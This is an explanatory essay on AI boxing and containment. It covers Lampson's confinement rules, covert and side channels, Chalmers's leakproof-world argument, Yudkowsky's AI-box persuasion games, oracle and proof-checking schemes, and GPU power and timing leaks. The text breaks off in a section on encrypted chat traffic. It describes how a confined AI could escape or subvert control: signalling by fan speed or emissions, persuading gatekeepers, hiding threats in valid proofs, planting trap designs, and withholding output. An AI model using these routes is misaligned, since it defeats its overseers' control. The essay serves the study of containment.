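# Can an AI sealed off from the world be useful, and can it be truly sealed?

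## What does it mean to isolate an AI?

AI boxing is the practice of running an AI in an environment meant to limit its effects on the outside world. It is also called containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. People propose it mostly for systems they do not understand. Developers who cannot predict what a new system will do want to test it before it can do harm, but testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) treat this difficulty as central in *The AGI Containment Problem*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) They see containment as a way to test such systems safely, and in the later paper they say outright that it is not a long-term solution.

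There are two objections to isolating an AI. First, an AI that affects nothing outside its box seems useless to anyone outside it. Second, the box may never be completely sealed, because a running computer draws power, gives off heat, takes time, and leaves traces in memory and on disk, and an observer can learn something from each of these. The strength of these objections depends on what "isolated" means, and people use the word for several different arrangements.

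### Forms of isolation

The simplest way to isolate an AI is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between its computer and others. Babcock and colleagues think an air gap helps but is not enough. Developers may add unplanned connections to get around a technical problem. The computer's circuits also emit radio waves that vary with the computation, so an AI could in principle send signals by adjusting its own calculations. A shielded room blocks these emissions, though in 2016 mainly armed forces used the technology. An air gap also does not stop an AI from altering the records of its own tests, or from changing the machine's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, so that something survives into the next test.

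Other barriers are software. A sandbox is a set of restrictions that an operating system places on a program, usually a list of the files and other resources it may use. A virtual machine goes further and gives the program an imitation computer with its own operating system. For the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up the leading sandboxes and virtual machines in a public database of security flaws. Every one had a critical flaw reported within the previous two years. These results are old and cover only particular products, but the rate of discovery suggested to them that many more flaws remained to be found.

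A simulated world isolates an AI by supplying all its experience from a program, such as a game, so the AI may have no sign that anything exists outside. The 2016 paper describes an imaginary AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. It finds bugs in the game and uses them to run its own code on the console. It then does the same to the computer that emulates the console and ends up on an ordinary server, where it might learn of the internet and humanity. Human players have in fact used bugs in the game to run arbitrary code.

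The idea of the sealed box came out of nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a sealed laboratory for assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. Sealing in something so small looked easy. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, compares a centimetre of wall around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge credited Drexler with extending the idea to superhuman AI, which people would confine so that they could examine and use its results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge thought this could not work. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time,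 and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof" simulated world, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to make that proposal precise in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement.

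### The program that must not leak

The words "legitimate" and "covert" come from Lampson (1973), *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a three-page paper about shared computers written long before any AI needed confining. The paper considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. Computer scientists already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. Lampson worried that the service might pass the data the customer willingly gave it to its owner. The customer can complain about wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

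Some of the leaks Lampson lists are crude. The service can store the data until its owner next calls it, write them into a file that the owner will read, or send a message to another program. Others are subtler. The service can encode data in the bill for its work, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also vary how much it computes, reads and writes. This changes how fast other programs on the same machine run, and a program belonging to the owner can detect the changes. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will carry information through it reliably as long as the effect on the system is not zero.

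Lampson sorted the routes into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the confined program can write and an unconfined one can read. Legitimate channels exist to carry information out, and the bill is Lampson's example. Covert channels were never intended to carry information at all, like the load that a program puts on the system. (Later authors stretched "covert" to take in misused storage as well.)

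To block these routes, the confined program must first be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Lampson then gives a rule that would be sufficient by itself, *total isolation*, under which the program calls no other program. This rule is too strict to be practical, because a program calls the operating system whenever it opens a file, and the system intervenes without being called whenever it allocates processor time. Lampson therefore relaxes it to *transitivity*, which lets a confined program call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. The operating system's supervisor, which manages everything else, cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

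Two more rules deal with leaks through the program's bill and its load on the system. Under *masking*, the caller determines everything that the confined program feeds into legitimate and covert channels. This can include the bill, and Lampson points out that purchase orders already work this way: the customer computes the price from published terms, and the vendor may refuse the job. Under *enforcement*, the supervisor must hold the program to the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk operations. This can be expensive enough that a customer may prefer to let a little information leak. The scheme's weakness is that a channel must be identified before it can be masked, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

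*The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, applies Lampson's four rules to AI word for word. The legitimate channel is a text terminal, and the example of a covert one is a cooling fan whose speed the AI varies to send Morse code. Applying the rules to AI is reasonable, but the two situations differ. Lampson's service has an owner outside who knows the code and is listening, while a confined AI may have no such listener. Lampson's rules also only keep the customer's data from getting out, so a program that obeyed them perfectly could still learn a great deal about the customer. Yampolskiy's definition covers both directions, because it refers to an *exchange* of information.

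### Three goals under one word

"Sealed" can mean that nobody outside learns about the AI, that the AI cannot send anything out, or that the AI cannot learn about the outside. The first two are outward sealing, because they concern information leaving the box, and the third is inward sealing. Different leaks threaten each kind.

| Goal | What threatens it |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside learns about the AI | Side channels; the visible scale of the computation (its compute footprint); traces left in memory, storage or hardware after it stops; anything the AI sends |
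| The AI cannot send anything out | Covert channels; messages hidden in its permitted output |
| The AI cannot learn about the outside | Training data, questions and other inputs; leftover files; flaws in a simulated world |

In practice, a system can meet one of these goals without meeting another. A company might keep its model behind a perfect barrier while outsiders can tell from the building's electricity supply that a very large computer is running there. If the AI can't vary the supply, it can't send anything by that route, but outsiders have still learned that it exists. Researchers who study an AI in a simulated world want to watch it without it finding out about them. Inward sealing can also support outward sealing, because Vinge's prisoner needs to know something about the masters to advise them cleverly. The 2017 guidelines of Babcock and colleagues therefore treat some facts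 as sensitive because an AI could use them to manipulate people.

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an observer can learn about it, though nobody meant to send anything. A covert channel is a route not intended for communication that a program inside the system deliberately uses to send information. The same wire or fan can be either, depending on whether there is a sender. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, studied computers that hold secrets at several levels of classification. To get data out through a covert channel, a spy usually needs a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden hostile purpose, to run among the secrets and feed them into the channel. But Proctor and Neumann noticed some special cases in which the spy doesn't need one, typically where the system shows how busy it is at each level. They called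 these covert channels too, but by the definitions above they are side channels. Side channels matter for AI because good behaviour does not close them. An AI with no wish to communicate won't use a covert channel, but its computation still gives off heat that an observer could measure.

### How much a leak gives away

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a sealed machine is running program A or program B, at even odds, and has a power reading that points to the right program 90% of the time, whichever is running. Before the reading the observer is missing one bit. Some doubt remains afterwards, and its size is the entropy

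H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the chance that the reading is wrong. With p = 0.1 the two terms come to about 0.332 and 0.137, or 0.469 bit together. The reading has therefore supplied 1 − H(0.1), about 0.53 bit. This difference, the uncertainty about the secret before the observation less the average uncertainty left after it, is the *mutual information* between secret and observation. A reading that is right half the time supplies none, since a coin would do as well.

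*Channel capacity* is the most information, in bits per second or per use, that a channel can carry reliably. It equals the largest mutual information that any mixture of inputs could produce. In the example, even odds give that maximum, so the capacity is also 0.53 bit per use. A sender could get arbitrarily close to that rate by spreading a long enough message over many uses with an error-correcting code. Capacity is the limit for a covert channel, where a sender can choose the signals that carry the most information. A side channel has no such sender, so the relevant measure is the mutual information for whatever inputs the computation happens to produce.

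Even a leak of half a bit per measurement can reveal a secret, because observers can often measure again. If the errors are independent and the secret stays the same, the majority of three such readings is right about 97% of the time, and the majority of five about 99%. Repetition also works with much less accurate measurements. Proctor and Neumann describe a channel that delivers an answer only once in about seventeen minutes, with each answer wrong a quarter of the time. By the formula above, one such answer carries less than a fifth of a bit, but a spy who listens for around five hours can reach 99% confidence. In another of their examples, noise reduces a channel with an apparent rate of one bit per second to a millionth of a bit per second, so a single yes or no takes almost twelve days to arrive.

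They concluded that this kind of noise delays a leak but doesn't prevent it, unless the information goes stale before the leak is complete. Repeated measurement also fails to recover the secret when every measurement has the same error, as with a badly calibrated meter, or when the computation happens only once. So to judge how serious a leak is, one needs to know its rate, how long the machine will run, and how small a secret would matter.

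### The perfect seal, defined

If any effect above zero will eventually carry a message, a perfect seal must allow no effect at all. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this condition for computer systems and calls it *noninterference*. When insiders and outsiders share a machine, the insiders do not interfere with the outsiders if nothing the insiders do affects what the outsiders can see. For every possible sequence of commands from both groups, the outsiders must see the same thing when the machine is run again without the insiders' commands.

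A boxed AI is perfectly sealed outward if nothing that happens inside the box affects what anyone outside can observe. The mutual information between what happens inside and what outsiders observe is then zero however the AI behaves, so the channel's capacity is also zero, and even repeated observations reveal nothing about the inside. Likewise, the box is perfectly sealed inward if nothing outside affects what the AI can observe.

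Noninterference is a property of a mathematical model, however, and Goguen and Meseguer's model was a deterministic machine with a definite set of outputs. A proof covers only the outputs in the model, so if the model leaves out the temperature of the exhaust air, the proof can be correct while the air carries information. The definition also misses facts that never vary. A perfectly constant power draw would reveal nothing about what the AI did, but it would still show roughly how big the machine was. Nor does the definition make an exception for output that people want. An AI that answers a single question for its operators has changed what they see, so by this standard it is not isolated.

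## Can an AI that sends nothing out be of any use?

A box that lets nothing out also lets no answers out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made this point about his own proposal, the leakproof simulated world. He wanted developers to create AI inside a simulation, where it could act freely without acting on anything outside, and to watch it until they knew whether it was benign. His argument that such a world cannot be fully leakproof takes only a few lines:

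1. An AI that is useful or interesting to people must have some effect on them.
2. At a minimum, people must be able to observe it.
3. When people observe a simulated world, information passes out of that world and affects them.
4. So a simulated world that leaks nothing is of no use or interest to anyone outside.

Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". His argument supports "pointless" better than "impossible", because it shows that nobody can have a perfect seal and a useful AI at once, not that a perfect seal would break any law of physics. Noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer's condition for a perfect seal, likewise rules out even a single answer from the AI.

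One could dispute the first premise because a sealed AI might matter for its own sake. Chalmers himself thinks switching off a simulation full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide. People might also value a sealed AI because they could open the box later, though they would get nothing from what the AI has worked out until they did.

Taken alone, the conclusion is mild, because the information that gets out could be a single digit. Chalmers needs a further step to make the leak dangerous. The people who built the simulation will presumably have some way to give the AI more access to their world, and many of the benefits of a very capable AI may depend on such access. An AI that can talk to them therefore only has to convince them. It can describe the diseases it would cure and the people who will die in the coming months if it stays inside. Chalmers thinks that an AI far beyond human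 level would find this easy, since it could work out from human psychology which messages lead to release. Even an AI that can't address its observers could behave in ways that make them let it out, if it had read enough human writing. (Chalmers infers that information must not leak in either, which is the problem of inward sealing.)

This further step depends on how much persuasive power intelligence brings, and Chalmers offers no evidence on that. He also limits it by expecting at least an initial period in which people can observe AIs near or somewhat above human level without giving up control. He therefore still recommends simulated worlds, with the barriers removed in stages. The AI would first get limited communication, and later a body and access to its own code.

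### Safe but useless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the argument more bluntly in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. That AI would be "safe, but useless", because it could not do the things its builders want it for, such as curing cancer or inventing things.

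Yudkowsky and Soares make a more original point about the person at the terminal. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and everyone hopes to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, because the AI is there to design what no human could. By building what it designs, she lets the AI act in the world, even if she never considers opening the box. Readers often take this for a claim that a clever AI could talk any guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably could, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

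The argument is strong for inventions that nobody can check, and Yudkowsky and Soares picture exactly that case. They compare verifying a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race with a powerful incentive to trick its users. It is weaker where Alice can tell what she is doing, or where the AI may only choose among things she already understands. They treat usefulness and danger as though both came through the same opening in the same amounts, so that any gain in one costs as much in the other. Whether that is so depends on the kind of answer people ask for. (They also say that developers no longer even try to box their models, although OpenAI said in November 2026 that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.)

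### What an answer is worth

Decision theory can help quantify the dispute. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments that are equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 100 units and the wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 50 on average. If an AI names the right treatment 90% of the time, following its advice is worth 90 on average, so the advice adds 40.

In general, the value of a signal *s* to somebody choosing an action *a* with payoff *U* is

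V = E[ maxₐ E(U | a, s) ] − maxₐ E(U | a).

The first term is what the doctor can expect from the best choice after seeing the signal, averaged over all possible signals. The second is what the doctor can expect from the best choice without seeing the signal. In the example, these are 90 and 50.

If the AI is perfectly sealed, the doctor may still see something, such as a green light on the outside of the box, but it does not depend on anything the AI has worked out. The doctor still thinks each treatment is equally likely to be right, so the best choice is still worth 50 and V is zero. A more intelligent AI or a longer look at the light would not change this. Chalmers's argument is correct in this exact sense.

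By the same arithmetic, an answer that is right 90% of the time adds 40 of the 50 points that a perfect answer would add, yet it carries only about 0.53 bit, as computed earlier for the power reading. If the right treatment were worth 100 million, the same 0.53 bit would add 40 million. The value of an answer depends on what the user has at stake, which bits do not measure. People can therefore severely restrict an AI's output channel and still get much of the benefit, provided they know which question to ask.

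The formula never gives a negative value, because the doctor can always ignore the signal. But the formula applies only if the doctor knows how reliable the signal is. Suppose the AI has aims of its own and names the wrong treatment every time, while the doctor believes it to be 90% reliable. Because of that mistaken trust, the doctor follows the advice and gets nothing, which is 50 less than a guess would have brought. A doctor who knew the truth would do the opposite of the AI's advice and get 100.

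The problem remains even if the AI has a good track record, because an AI that is usually right can still leave its users worse off than if they had guessed. Suppose it answers a hundred yes-or-no questions, where a correct answer earns the user 100 on ninety-nine of them and 10,000 on the last. The AI answers the first ninety-nine correctly and is deliberately wrong on the last. A user who always follows its advice collects 9,900, while one who flips a coin each time collects 9,950 on average.

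The risk grows when the AI can propose its own options. With two familiar treatments, the worst it can do is make the doctor pick the wrong one. With a treatment the AI designed, the loss may be far greater. Suppose such a treatment is worth 100 if it is what it seems and -10,000 if it is a trap. If more than about one design in two hundred is a trap, the doctor does better by guessing between the two familiar treatments. Alice is in this position, and she has no way of knowing what proportion of the designs are traps.

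### The AI-box experiments

Advice can also do harm by changing what the user wants to do. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show this with a role-play in which he played a boxed AI and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and won a small sum by refusing to the end. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or rely on a trick of wording, so he won only if the gatekeeper freely chose to release the AI.

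Yudkowsky won against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. People then began to offer stakes in the thousands, and he played three more games. Yudkowsky (2008) reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the other two and gave up because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he won three of five games. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong, also lists 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached the gatekeepers himself, set no time limit and won many but not all. In 2013, a player called Tuxedage posted about two wins and three losses.

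These games show that some people who have resolved to say no can be persuaded, but they don't show how often. Yudkowsky's five opponents were not a random sample, because for the early games he accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Even if the sample had been random, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players also keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what worked. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

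Holding out in the game is easier than guarding a real AI in some ways and harder in others. The person playing the AI is not a superintelligence and has only a few hours. But a gatekeeper who gives in loses only a few dollars and releases nothing. The rules also forbid the most obvious defence, which is to consult other people. In a discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by a player who lost to a bored gatekeeper, one reader said they would want to think overnight about whatever a real AI told them and ask other sensible people.

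Better-controlled evidence now exists on persuasion in general. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which people answered trivia questions and forecast near-future events while a persuader pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The researchers paid quiz takers for being correct and human persuaders for being convincing. Language models, including one from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 generation, were more persuasive than the humans. Those models are far behind the best of late 2026. Changing someone's quiz answer is very different from persuading a trained guard to open a box, but the payment for correct answers did give quiz takers a reason to resist being misled.

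### Oracles and short answers

If free conversation is risky and silence is useless, one compromise is an oracle, a confined AI that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied the idea at length in *Thinking Inside the Box*, and Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is a shorter treatment. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent oracle would be safer than an AI that acts, though boxing alone would not make it safe. The box removes many escape routes that an AI with access to factories would have. An oracle is also easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want an acting AI to have very different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

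Users can also test an oracle. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively checking, say, a thousand of the answers. Users must pick these at random after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. The checks help less when a trap does more harm. In the earlier example, a trap meant a loss of 10,000, and the advice became worthless if one answer in two hundred was a trap. A thousand perfect checks would find at least one such trap more than 99% of the time. But if a trap means a loss of a million, one in twenty thousand makes the advice worthless, and a thousand checks would find one only about 5% of the time. Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. They could deceive the user only if they all happened to choose the same lie.

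Another approach is to shorten the answers. Armstrong would let an oracle say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to win the user over. Babcock and colleagues, in a talk on their containment paper, say the strictest possible policy is to allow only a few multiple-choice questions, because the few bits in the answers leave no room for hidden messages or tricks.

Twenty yes-or-no answers add up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible messages, which is only a little more than four random letters can spell. Twenty bits can't hold an argument for release or the design of a machine, but an AI could use them to pick one of a million plans that people had already written down. If the plans differ enough, that choice gives it a great deal of influence. The timing of the answers must also be fixed, because an AI that can choose the second at which it says yes within a window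 of about seventeen minutes can send another ten bits through the delay.

Yampolskiy designed a protocol around such short answers, hoping to delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. In this protocol, a "safe question" is one that people could answer without the AI and whose possible answers seem equally likely to them. In his example, which resembles the doctor's problem, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. At worst, the AI names the wrong one, a mistake the scientist could have made alone. If exactly one candidate works, the scientist would choose wrongly half the time without the AI, so a correct one-bit answer saves eighteen months on average.

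The safety of such a question comes from the work people do before and after it. They must already have both candidates, and they must test whichever one the AI names. The method cannot produce a cure that nobody has thought of, and it fails if one candidate has a danger that the AI can foresee but the tests would miss.

The extreme case is an experiment that returns one bit. Researchers run an AI in a closed simulation, then destroy everything except the answer to a yes-or-no question they fixed in advance, such as whether the AI took more than half of the available resources. They are studying the AI rather than taking its advice. The answer can be informative, but an AI that suspects a test can control it by behaving well. By the formula above, the bit has no value if the researchers would do the same thing whichever answer came back. A useful bit must be able to change their decision,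 so the AI always has some influence over them.

### Answers that need no trust

Some answers can be checked completely, no matter who wrote them. A proof is the clearest case, since checking each step is usually far easier than finding the proof. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) considers a brilliant genie who hates humanity and sits in a bottle with a filter. The owner sets the filter to block every message except a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The genie cannot pass off a false proof, but it might choose, from the many valid proofs, one that also contains a coded threat.

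Christiano's remedy is for the filter to report only whether the genie succeeded, always after exactly ten minutes. The owner can then extract a proof one bit at a time by questioning a series of fresh genies. The owner first asks whether there is a proof of length one, then of length two, and so on until a genie finds one. The next questions are whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, then with 00 or 01, and so on. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie has picked it. This takes about two questions for each bit of the proof, and a more efficient version needs only about eighty questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

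The scheme needs every genie to produce a proof whenever it can. Christiano supposed that the threat of destruction would ensure this. Readers replied that genies in identical positions might all hold back, without communicating, until the search reached a proof that served them. Christiano then added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The objection concerns the genies' motives, not the filter. A sound checker still rejects every invalid proof, although a hostile genie can withhold a proof or choose among valid ones.

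In November 2026 mathematicians relied on such a checker for the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. There was no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier about any proof of this kind.

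The first question is whether the formal statement means what it should, since Lean checks reasoning and will accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Alpöge had used Mathlib's definition, which experts had reviewed long before. The code must also compile, and according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), dozens of people compiled it and exported identical files. Someone must then check that none of the 17 million lines changed a definition or added an axiom. To do this, the community wrote the hypothesis again from scratch in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was the statement Alpöge had proved.

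Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that does the checking. The kernel has had such a bug, which its developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. The community therefore ran the exported proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file, through several kernels written by different people. One accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. The certificate covers only the statement they checked and, as 科学网 noted in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), does not extend to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's announcement also covered.

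None of this required anyone to trust Claude, or even to understand the proof. But Claude was not in a box. Alpöge had guided it for months, so the episode is better evidence about checking an AI's work than about what a sealed AI could produce. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is closer to the boxed case, because for most of its several hundred results, one question went in as a single prompt and one document came out. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Readers still have to find the mistakes themselves in papers without such code.

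The Riemann proof also shows what a strict box would give up. Its owners would keep the verdict, which is one bit, and destroy the 61.6 gigabytes, which could hold nearly 500 billion bits. The verdict alone would be valuable because it would establish every theorem that assumes the hypothesis. But mathematicians also want the ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting them will take years. People would have to read what the AI wrote to do it, and Christiano's worry about a message hidden in a valid proof would then apply again.

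### Beyond mathematics

Fischer (2022), in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, extends this kind of checking beyond theorems to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP. These are yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a delivery route shorter than a given length exists, the route itself is the certificate. Fischer warns that if no valid certificate arrives, the user can't tell whether the answer is no or the AI has failed or refused. Fischer also warns that the user should not read the certificate, because the AI chose it.

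Fischer goes further with interactive proofs, in which a checker asks a series of partly random questions of a prover it doesn't trust. The checker will almost certainly catch a prover that makes a false claim. Fischer points out that this works, in principle, for every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In PSPACE a prover can prove a "no" as well as a "yes", so it can hide the answer only by staying silent.

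All these methods need a question in exact mathematical form. Some engineering questions have one, such as whether a program can ever write outside its own memory. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hope to go much further and protect real machines and infrastructure with proofs that people can validate whatever the aims of the AI that found them. But a proof about a machine is a proof about a model of the machine, and somebody has to make sure that the model is right. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says this would take models that people can audit and that capture both the physical phenomena and the social conditions on which human flourishing depends. ARIA expects such models to be possible eventually, but calls the technology for certifying AI systems that act in the physical world "as-yet-unproven".

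The doctor's question can't be put in that form. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a treatment works and does no harm, so the nearest thing to a proof checker is a clinical trial. Like a proof checker, a trial doesn't depend on trusting whoever proposed the treatment. But it takes years, exposes patients to the treatment, and can miss harms that are rare or appear after it ends.

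## What can energy use and timing reveal about a computation?

The second objection to isolation is that a computer running an AI leaks information even if the AI gives no answers. The best-studied leaks are through the power a chip draws and the time it takes. Both can depend on what the chip is computing. Power draw can vary with the computation because a chip spends much of its energy switching transistors between 0 and 1.

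### Why power depends on data

Every switch charges or discharges a little capacitance, which is the capacity of wires and transistors to hold electric charge. Engineers approximate the power this takes, called dynamic power, as

P ≈ α C V² f,

where C is the capacitance of the circuit, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the activity, or the average fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle. Suppose C, V² and f multiply to 100 watts. A computation with an activity of 0.1 then draws 10 watts, and one with an activity of 0.2 draws 20. (A chip also draws some power when nothing switches, which the formula leaves out.)

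The amount of switching depends on both the operation and the values. Multiplying two numbers causes more switching than copying one. If eight wires go from 00000000 to 00000001, one switches, but if they go to 11111111, all eight do. The same instruction can therefore draw different amounts of power for different data.

The data being processed can greatly affect how much power an AI chip uses. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra and colleagues tested an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They had it multiply large matrices of the same size, filled with either a single fixed value or random values. Multiplying the random matrices took 67% more power. The researchers suspected that bit flips were the cause, because the chip has 3,456 multiplying units with 192 input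 bits each, so more than 660,000 input bits can flip from one cycle to the next.

A program that takes the same time for every input can still reveal something about the input through its power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises a later study by Gregersen and colleagues, in which changing the data changed an A100's power draw by nearly 40% while the average running time stayed the same to the microsecond.

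Most such differences are much smaller than 40%, and random noise hides them in any single measurement, but averaging many measurements can reveal them. If each reading has an independent random error of typical size σ, the errors partly cancel, and the sum of n of them has a typical size of only σ√n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves an error of σ/√n. Suppose a chip draws 100 watts for one secret value and 100.1 watts for another, and a reading is typically off by 1 watt. One reading barely helps distinguish the two values. The average of 10,000 readings is typically off by 0.01 watt, a tenth of the difference, which is small enough to tell them apart reliably. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many readings.

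In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured radio emissions from a GPU. They ran the same computation repeatedly and averaged 500 recordings for each input, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 22. An observer of a sealed AI may see a long computation only once. Even then, as Horvath and colleagues point out, a single recording of a neural network contains many observations of the same weight, one of the numbers the network learned in training. This is because the weights stay the same while the network runs, and a language model reuses them for every word it writes.

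### From encryption keys to AI models

Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun made power analysis famous in 1999. They worked out a device's secret key from recordings of the power it drew while encrypting data, as Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) recount in *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*. This required attaching measuring equipment to the device.

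Later processors had built-in power meters that software could read. In the PLATYPUS study, researchers used a program without special privileges to read Intel's meter and recover encryption keys. Linux then restricted access to the meter. The Hertzbleed study showed that an observer may not need a meter. A processor that draws too much power lowers its clock frequency, so data that take more energy to process can also take longer, which lets an observer learn about power use from timing alone.

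All of these are side channels, but researchers have also shown that programs can deliberately send signals across air gaps, usually at low rates. Wolf and colleagues, for example, achieved about one bit per second.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It assumes an observer who is a cloud customer sharing a GPU with the victim and who reads the GPU's power and temperature with NVIDIA's standard tools, which need no special privileges. Larger models draw more power and heat the chip faster. From two minutes of readings, a classifier correctly named the family of a language model 95% of the time and that of a vision model 91% of the time. It also identified size settings, such as the number of layers, with 100% accuracy. But the classifier was trained and tested on recordings of the same few public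 models, so the result shows that an observer can recognise a known model, not that they could describe an unfamiliar one. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable these readings where security matters more.

### Power gating and training data

A chip can also save energy by cutting the power to parts it isn't using, which is called power gating. Intel builds an accelerator for matrix multiplication, AMX, into its recent server processors. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that it powers down in stages. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the accelerator is fully powered and up to 20,000 if it has been idle long enough. An ordinary program on the same processor core can therefore time its own multiplications to detect whether another program has used the accelerator recently.

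The team, mostly from North Carolina State University, used this to find out what an AI had been trained on, without seeing its answers. Some networks save work by stopping early when they are confident of an answer. Networks tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so those examples lead to less computation, which the researchers could detect from the accelerator's delay afterwards. They could tell whether an example had been in the training data with 81% accuracy for a transformer and above 99% for an image classifier. They also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only some of its subnetworks, called experts, and identified the chosen expert every time, again without seeing the model's answers.

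If half of the examples an observer tests were in the training data, 81% accuracy yields about 0.3 bit per example. The test recognised 78% of the training examples but also wrongly flagged 16% of the others, so its results are weaker when training examples are rare. If only one candidate in a hundred had been in the training data, more than 95% of the flagged examples would be false alarms. Both tests also used networks that can stop early, and a network that always does the same amount of work would not leak information this way.

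Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. The most practical complete fix the researchers found would raise power use by 2% to 12%. Senior author Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz calls the work a proof of concept in NC State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* and expects researchers to find many similar flaws.

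### Topics of encrypted conversations

Timing also leaks over networks. Chat services encrypt their traffic, but they usually send a reply in pieces as the model produces it. Each piece contains one or a few tokens, which are words or parts of words. Encryption hides the text, but anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, can still see the length of each piece and when it arrives.

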